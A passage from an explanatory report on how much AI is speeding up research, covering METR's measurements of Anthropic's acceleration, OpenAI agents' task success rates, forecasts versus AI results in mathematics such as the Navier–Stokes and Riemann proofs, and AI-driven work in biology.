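They are much weaker evidence about programming in general. Like the web browser and C compiler that AI agents wrote earlier, a rewrite has an unusually complete specification. Nobody did the same job without AI, so the "year or two" is an expert's guess, of the kind that the 2025 trial found unreliable. Still, the guess would have to be more than three times the true figure for there to be no speed-up. People also write about their successes more often than about rewrites they abandoned. Many companies would never have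 paid a team to spend two years on a rewrite, so the labour AI saved may be worth much less than two years of a team's wages.

### Code counts and staff surveys at Anthropic

AI researchers are the people whose speed matters most for forecasts of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The share of code that AI writes, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had predicted would reach 90%, is also a weak measure of productivity, because it doesn't account for how much the code is worth.

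Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that, if a line of code was still worth as much as before, the eightfold increase in code meant that coding agents alone must have given Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2 (Kwa 2026). In a simple version of this kind of argument, research output equals code multiplied by other work, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the power for code is one third, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research, and if it is one half, 2.8 times. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the same two powers give only 1.6 and 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

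Anthropic has also surveyed its staff, and the gains they report have risen quickly. In late 2025, 132 of its engineers reported a 50% boost to their productivity, according to an O'Reilly article. One of the company's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the forum user wunan, suspected that these figures were inflated. The reported uplift for Claude Mythos Preview was 4. Some answers in informal polls on the company's Slack were as high as 12 by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

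These numbers can't be read as a trend, because different groups answered different questions. It is also unclear what respondents mean by an uplift of 4. Under the demanding interpretation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, someone who lost all AI help would have to do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking, to make up for the loss. Redwood Research considered an uplift that large very unlikely. A programmer who writes code four times as fast with AI but spends most of the day on other things could also honestly report an uplift of 4, though their overall uplift would be far smaller.

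METR had already objected to one of these surveys when Anthropic used it to support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited the survey, of its own staff, as evidence that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the survey did little to establish this, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

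### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the most thorough outside look at an AI company's speed when it examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

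The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, and includes models it has not released. METR compared how quickly the best scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth of AECI per year since October 2025 / growth per year before

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously had in almost two.

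Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier system card. It also makes it hard to maintain that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looks only at public models could argue this.

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about whether METR chose the right analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The most important alternative, which includes models from all developers, lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

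The estimate is a ratio, so it is sensitive to the earlier rate. If Anthropic's measured progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration. With an earlier rate 36% higher and the same recent rate, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, then under the square-root assumption from the previous section, an acceleration of 1.9 implies that AI makes researchers about six times as fast, while 1.4 implies about three times.

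Based on the AECI and everything else it saw, METR judged overall that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that some of the coverage left out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, said only that the company was developing AI at around twice the speed of a year before. METR is uncertain how far better test scores carry over to messier work, and Anthropic's tests are running out of questions that its best models get wrong.

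#### How much of it is due to AI?

Faster progress in AI does not show that AI caused the speed-up. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that three of four measures of capability were rising faster, and attributed this to reasoning models, which companies could have developed without help from AI.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence for this, and the company's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025. It is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

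METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon. Anthropic's acceleration so far has therefore come from people working with AI rather than from AI replacing them.

The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra compared the staff's answers with the uplift needed to double the pace of progress. Cotra's starting estimate is 4 to 9, but a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it requires ever more labour. After several months the uplift might have to be around 10, which is close to the 12 that some staff reported.

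The agreement makes the Slack polls harder to dismiss, but each figure is too uncertain to confirm the other. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents hadn't thought much about their answers. Cotra's figure of 10 depends on assumptions about how labour and computation combine, and Cotra says much higher or lower values are plausible.

#### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could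 publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

The redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, which seems careful but was not made under ideal conditions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

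The hidden evidence might not settle the question either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### The threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic has made a commitment that depends on this measurement. According to Cotra, the company's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold that is reached if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The faster progress must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computation or other inputs.

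In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

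Anthropic then stated in the filing for its share offering that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought it already had. The company announced in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

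Both views of the evidence remain possible. Twice the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025 may be less than twice the fastest sustained rate before AI helped, so METR's finding does not necessarily satisfy the first condition. But the policy counts expectations as well as observations, and Anthropic now expects a doubling. Because the announcement rests partly on a forecast, it is not an independent measurement, and counting it as further evidence of acceleration risks counting the same internal data twice.

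Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported this estimate in September. The share does not translate directly into a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work by itself and did not help with the rest, people would finish 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads.

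### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI has published two accounts of how AI is changing its research. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and often using several agents at once. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably would not increase as much as these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

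In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how often agents finished tasks that researchers gave them. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of jobs that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users (also reported in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

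The practical value of these rates depends on how much extra work a failure causes. The table shows a hypothetical case in which each task takes a person three hours, setting up and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. The average time per task is then 1/3 + (1 − *s*) × 3 hours, where *s* is the agent's success rate.

| Work | Success rate | Speed-up under these assumptions |
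|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.1 |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 1.5 |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 1.1 |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 1.2 |

Doubling the success rate therefore takes AI from slightly useful to clearly useful on these tasks, but it does not make researchers several times faster. The assumptions leave out some benefits, since a researcher can run many agents at once and may learn something from a failed attempt. They also leave out mistakes that the researcher fails to notice.

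A success rate of 46% implies a 50% time horizon of roughly two to four hours on OpenAI's own work. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's test tasks. The gap fits Naam's finding that horizons inside the companies are much shorter than those on METR's tests. However, OpenAI's researchers choose the agents' tasks and may choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

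OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily, which suggests that they find them useful. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median would come to $600,000 a year. But OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, and researchers do not spend their own money, so these figures are better evidence of how much researchers use AI than of how much faster it makes them.

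### Controlled comparisons, self-reports and trends

Only METR's two developer experiments randomly assigned work to be done with or without AI. The other measures depend on people's opinions of their own speed or on trends that could have several causes.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Uplift of 0.84 | Controlled comparison |
| METR's follow-up, begun in August 2025 | Uplift of 1.22 for returning developers, 1.04 for new ones | Controlled comparison, with many developers and tasks missing |
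| GitHub's rewrite | Three and a half months instead of one or two years | One case and an engineer's estimate of the alternative |
| Surveys and polls of Anthropic's staff | Uplift of 1.5 in late 2025, with some answers of 12 by October 2026 | Self-report |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | Eight times the 2024 level | Trend |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks | 46%, up from 23% in March | Trend in the company's own estimates |
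| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 with all developers' models | Trend |
| AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration | About 80% | METR's judgment, partly from redacted evidence |

The best-controlled evidence is also the oldest, and it covers open-source programmers rather than AI researchers. A company could test its own researchers by taking AI away from a randomly chosen group for a few weeks, but if it thinks AI has doubled its pace, it would expect that group to work at half speed. METR has suggested several designs that might work better than its follow-up, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants cannot withhold, and assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would probably attract even fewer volunteers than the follow-up did.

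## Mathematics: what was predicted and what happened

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to check than forecasts about how much AI speeds up research, because tests have scores, competitions have medal thresholds, and mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is correct. Forecasters have made numerical forecasts about many such results since 2021, and almost all of them underestimated the pace of progress.

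### From school problems to Olympiad gold

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. At the time, the best model scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, close to what the forecasters had expected three years later.

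At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), some of the world's best high-school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating how suddenly AI would improve and looked for an event to which they would assign different odds. They settled on whether an AI would be good enough to win an IMO gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, gave this an 8% chance, while Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, gave it at least 16%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave the same event a 2.3% chance and AI experts gave it 8.6%.

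Google DeepMind's AlphaProof came within a point of gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores, each having solved five of the six problems. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson won $100 from Ernest Davis, an AI expert at New York University, who had bet that no AI would reach gold by December 2026.

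A reader who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. The shift is small because both had thought the medal unlikely. Christiano did better on a related forecast, in which he gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of an Olympiad by 2025. None of the medal-winning systems solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest that year.

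### Forecasts of original results

Most forecasters expected original mathematics to take AI far longer than Olympiad problems, which have known answers. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. People had solved only one before OpenAI's AI solved another in September 2026.

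Forecasters who followed AI closely also failed to predict the breakthrough. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

In August 2025 Todd also joined LEAP, a standing panel of forecasters, and predicted scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with checkable answers. He expected 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

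Mathematicians' judgments of AI went out of date within months. In January 2026 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Epoch AI's podcast that the best systems could handle problems at about contest level, and that within a year they might settle "mildly interesting conjectures", meaning statements that somebody had published and, ideally, spent a few hours on. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called the assessment obsolete by May. In August, Schneier (2026) still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*. That month OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success and had not solved any Millennium problems "(yet)", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major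 Open Mathematics Problems*.

The last column below gives the Brier score (lower is better) where the forecast was a probability.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters (2021): 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Steinhardt's forecasters (2021): 52% on MATH by June 2025 | Above 90% by late 2024 | About 40 points too low |
| Yudkowsky (2021): at least 16% for IMO gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.71 or better |
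| Christiano (2021): 8% for the same | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament (2022): 8.6% for the same | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.84 |
| Superforecasters (2022): 2.3% for the same | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.95 |
| AI researchers (December 2024): unsolved problem by about 2054 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | 28 years too late |
| Todd: 7% for a Millennium problem by December 2027 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Brier score 0.86 |
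| Todd (2025): 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | 62 points too low |
| Todd (2025): 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | More than three years too late |
| Litt (January 2026): mildly interesting conjectures within a year | A famous conjecture in May 2026 | Too cautious |

The fictional scenario *The Rising Sea* came unusually close to what happened. It depicted an IMO gold medal for AI in mid-2025 and a million-line computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture in early 2026. It also depicted AI reasoning as confined to formally verifiable subjects, a limit that is still disputed.

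### The results of 2026

#### Erdős problems

AI's first original results mostly answered questions from the thousands posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Many were still open only because nobody with the right background had looked at them. At a July panel recorded as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University pointed out that an AI that solves 1% of 1,000 such problems has written ten good papers, a fantastic year for a mathematician.

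The unit distance problem was different because many people had worked on it since 1946. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a carefully spaced grid gives slightly more such pairs than a simple one, and he believed that no arrangement could do much better. In May, OpenAI asked an unreleased general-purpose model whether Erdős was right, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model found a better arrangement using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. OpenAI's staff verified the proof and showed it to outside mathematicians before announcing the result.

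Litt called the OpenAI model's solution the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Kontorovich said that human mathematicians used its techniques a week later to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof resolves it, but the proof does not cover a fluid with no external force.

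About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's staff managed the search but did not supply the argument. They gave each group of agents a different version of the problem, and moved agents over from the other Millennium problems once about 100 agents had solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. They also used OpenAI's coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

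The credit is disputed. OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had solved a different version of the question about fluids without viscosity. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the pair's method. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

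#### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, meaning as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Lean accepted the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the 372 had yet been understood by any human. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI's help and said it introduces a "completely new bizarre code".

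People contributed much less to these results than to the one on Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only some of the results have Lean proofs.

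A few results contradicted expert opinion. In 2007 Aaronson and a colleague asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently, given the right source of classical information. Most experts thought it couldn't, but the model proved that it can. In November OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n*^(9/4). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2.

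#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On the evening of 19 November 2026, a dinner guest asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was "still several more years" away. Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude the next day.

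Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could read that, so everything depended on the checking. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
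- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately confirmed this and a proof of the more general hypothesis for a family of related functions. A version of only 76,000 lines existed five days after the release.

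*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge, a number theorist, had guided Claude for months. Because the claimed proof was a collaboration, it is weaker evidence than the October results of what AI can do alone, although the theorem is more famous.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. The result concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, a sum of products that resembles the better-known determinant. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Mathematicians had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

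#### The smooth Poincaré conjecture

In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a counterexample. The conjecture was that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as the ordinary sphere. Two spaces have the same topology if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if such a map can also be smooth in both directions, which is a stricter test. For example, *y* = *x*³ is smooth and reversible, but its inverse is not smooth at zero, where its graph is vertical.

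Lean checked that one such exception exists. The checked theorem does not cover the papers' further results, including that there are infinitely many exceptions (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). The model also gave another proof, which has no Lean version yet and depends more visibly on earlier human work. That proof follows a programme Morrison helped to develop and uses tools Morrison had defined with two colleagues (Morrison, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026).

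### Why the forecasts were too slow

AI probably progressed so fast in mathematics mainly because answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell which answers are correct, and in mathematics a computer can often do this for far more attempts than people could mark.

Checking also makes a low success rate useful. If a model proves a statement once in 1,000 independent tries on average, it will produce about ten proofs in 10,000 tries, and the chance of getting none is below 0.01%. Without a checker, somebody would have to read all 10,000 attempts to find the proofs. In January, Litt thought models might already settle some minor conjectures if given a million tries each.

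Forecasters also misread early progress. Todd did not fully appreciate that on this kind of curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Each step roughly doubles the odds of success, which are the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. If the odds keep doubling from a score of 2%, the scores are about 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84 and 91%. The first three doublings add 12 points and the next three add 43, though each doubling is an equal improvement.

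Scores on FrontierMath roughly followed this pattern. The best models solved under 2% of the problems when it launched in November 2024. With 2% as the starting point, the odds of solving a problem doubled about every 2.6 months until the end of 2025, then about every two months until September 2026. Growth was fairly steady, with some acceleration, although it looked like a sudden leap.

Many people, including Todd, had also expected models to do better on hard problems with known answers than on new mathematics. Litt said in January that models had not really succeeded where creativity was required. He thought the biggest obstacle was that they could not do any task that takes a human six months. He also rated them poor at number theory, but four months later the unit distance construction drew on number theory.

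Outsiders who judged AI by the models they could use were also bound to be late in recognising its progress, because some of the relevant information was private. OpenAI started training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August, eight days before the model found the proof. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

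### Will AI research follow the same path?

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. They did not say how solving these problems would lead to AI that surpasses people at everything else. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives an argument for that link, which persuaded him to expect AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

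Patel argues that AI's strengths in mathematics, persistence in trying things and the ability to connect ideas from fields that few people know together, are also useful in AI research. Companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they can test that by experiment without a theory of why it works. In Patel's view, working through a long list of conjectures adds little to mathematics, where the aim is to understand, but the equivalent in machine learning would be enormously valuable.

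His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Many researchers already knew its central idea, attention. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks people could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weakest on the cost of checking results. A computer can check most proofs cheaply, but testing a training method requires training a model. As a made-up example, if checking a proof costs $1 and a small training run costs $10,000, testing 10,000 attempts costs $10,000 in mathematics and $100 million in AI research. Results from small runs may also fail to hold for large ones. AI researchers will therefore need a much higher success rate than the mathematics agents did, which makes judgment about what to try more important.

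#### Ord: proof is only part of mathematics

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, written in August 2026 before the Navier–Stokes result, Ord finds that judgment missing. He places proof in the middle of a range of mathematical work. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations, over the last forty years, and they are now taking over proof. He ranks asking the right questions and opening new fields above proof.

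Ord argues that brute force cannot find good questions. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows 50⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁶, different 80-character lines of text, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that tested a million lines a second would never reach the unit distance problem. A yes-or-no question also contains almost all the information in its answer. If the theorem takes *b* bits to write down, the question supplies *b* − 1 of them, and the proof settles the last one.

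He adds that nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions, so developers have no reliable reward for training the skill. He says there is very little evidence on whether AI has this skill, and acknowledges that AI could acquire it quickly.

The later results don't contradict this point, because people had posed all the famous problems described above. However, the model's strange new code for the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that AI can invent methods and objects while working on a proof, which Ord lists in a footnote as another important kind of work.

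Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without any ability to ask powerful questions. This is a partly fair answer for AI research, because researchers in the field already have a question to work on, namely which changes make the model better. An AI that only answers questions could make a lot of progress on it. But a training method can be changed in a vast number of ways, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must by definition match the best people at choosing among them. The mathematical results are good evidence that AI can carry out well-specified research, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which research to pursue.

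#### Tao: checking is the bottleneck

In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician from before the September results, Patel suggested that AI could make discoveries as Johannes Kepler did, by trying one relationship after another against good data. Tao answered that AI has already made generating ideas almost effortless, and that the hard part now is checking them and working out which ones move a subject forward.

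Lean has since removed half of that difficulty for mathematics, because it can check that a proof is correct even when nobody understands it, though not whether the proof matters. Tao also expected teams of humans and AI to dominate mathematics for much longer. The Riemann proof fits that forecast, but the hundreds of October results, most of which needed only one prompt, do not.

Tao's examples from the history of science are a stronger objection to Patel's inference. Copernicus's model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but predicted their positions less accurately until Kepler improved it. Johann Bode's rule for the distances of the planets fitted the planets then known and correctly predicted Uranus, but failed badly for Neptune. A search that kept whatever fitted best at the time would have rejected Copernicus's model and accepted Bode's rule. Tao thinks an idea's value depends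 so much on what people later do with it that reinforcement learning may never teach a model to recognise that value.

AI research is somewhat better protected, because companies can repeat an experiment at a larger scale within months instead of waiting a century for the discovery of a new planet. But Tao points out that deep learning was a niche subject for a long time before it produced much. Douglas believes people could have found the transformer two years sooner, and an automated search might well have done so. The same search, run in the 1990s and judged by the next test score, could also have abandoned neural networks altogether.

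## Science outside mathematics and open-ended research

In most sciences, checking an AI's idea takes more work than checking a proof in Lean, because someone has to run an experiment, which can take from a few hours to several years. Whether AI will surpass the best scientists therefore depends partly on how well it does when feedback is slow and scarce.

State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* counts a discovery as made by AI from start to finish only if the AI drives the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and evidence, and independent scientists validate the result. Several results from 2025 and 2026 meet part of that standard.

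### Proposals that experiments tested

In September 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University described new viruses with AI-written genomes in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used Evo, a model that learned to predict DNA much as a language model predicts text. The researchers chose ΦX174, a well-studied virus that infects bacteria, as a template, trained the model further on its relatives and filtered the output by computer. They then built about 300 of the proposed genomes and put them into *E. coli*. Sixteen produced working viruses, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. A success rate of about 5% was good enough because the researchers could quickly test hundreds of genomes.

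AI can also choose the next experiment. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein in a mixture that contains a cell's machinery but no living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the previous best method. People chose the goal and how to measure it, and they prepared the chemicals. The work resembles tuning a program more than developing a theory, because GPT-5 was searching for a better score on one protein.

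Medicine has some of the slowest tests. Software from Insilico Medicine identified the protein TNIK as a possible target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and proposed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested the molecules, and after about 18 months the company had a candidate drug, rentosertib. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 people on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 on a placebo.

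Evidence from patients is stronger than evidence from cell cultures, but these groups were very small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (11 to 186 ml for the drug and −116 to 76 ml for the placebo), and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. A larger trial could still show that the drug does little.

In all three projects, people chose the question and AI searched for answers. The projects are good evidence that AI can find useful things in biology, but they provide little evidence about whether it can run a research programme.

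### The attack on HAWK

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, lies between mathematics and engineering. An attack starts from a mathematical idea, but people can often test it by running it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found in 60 hours for about $100,000.

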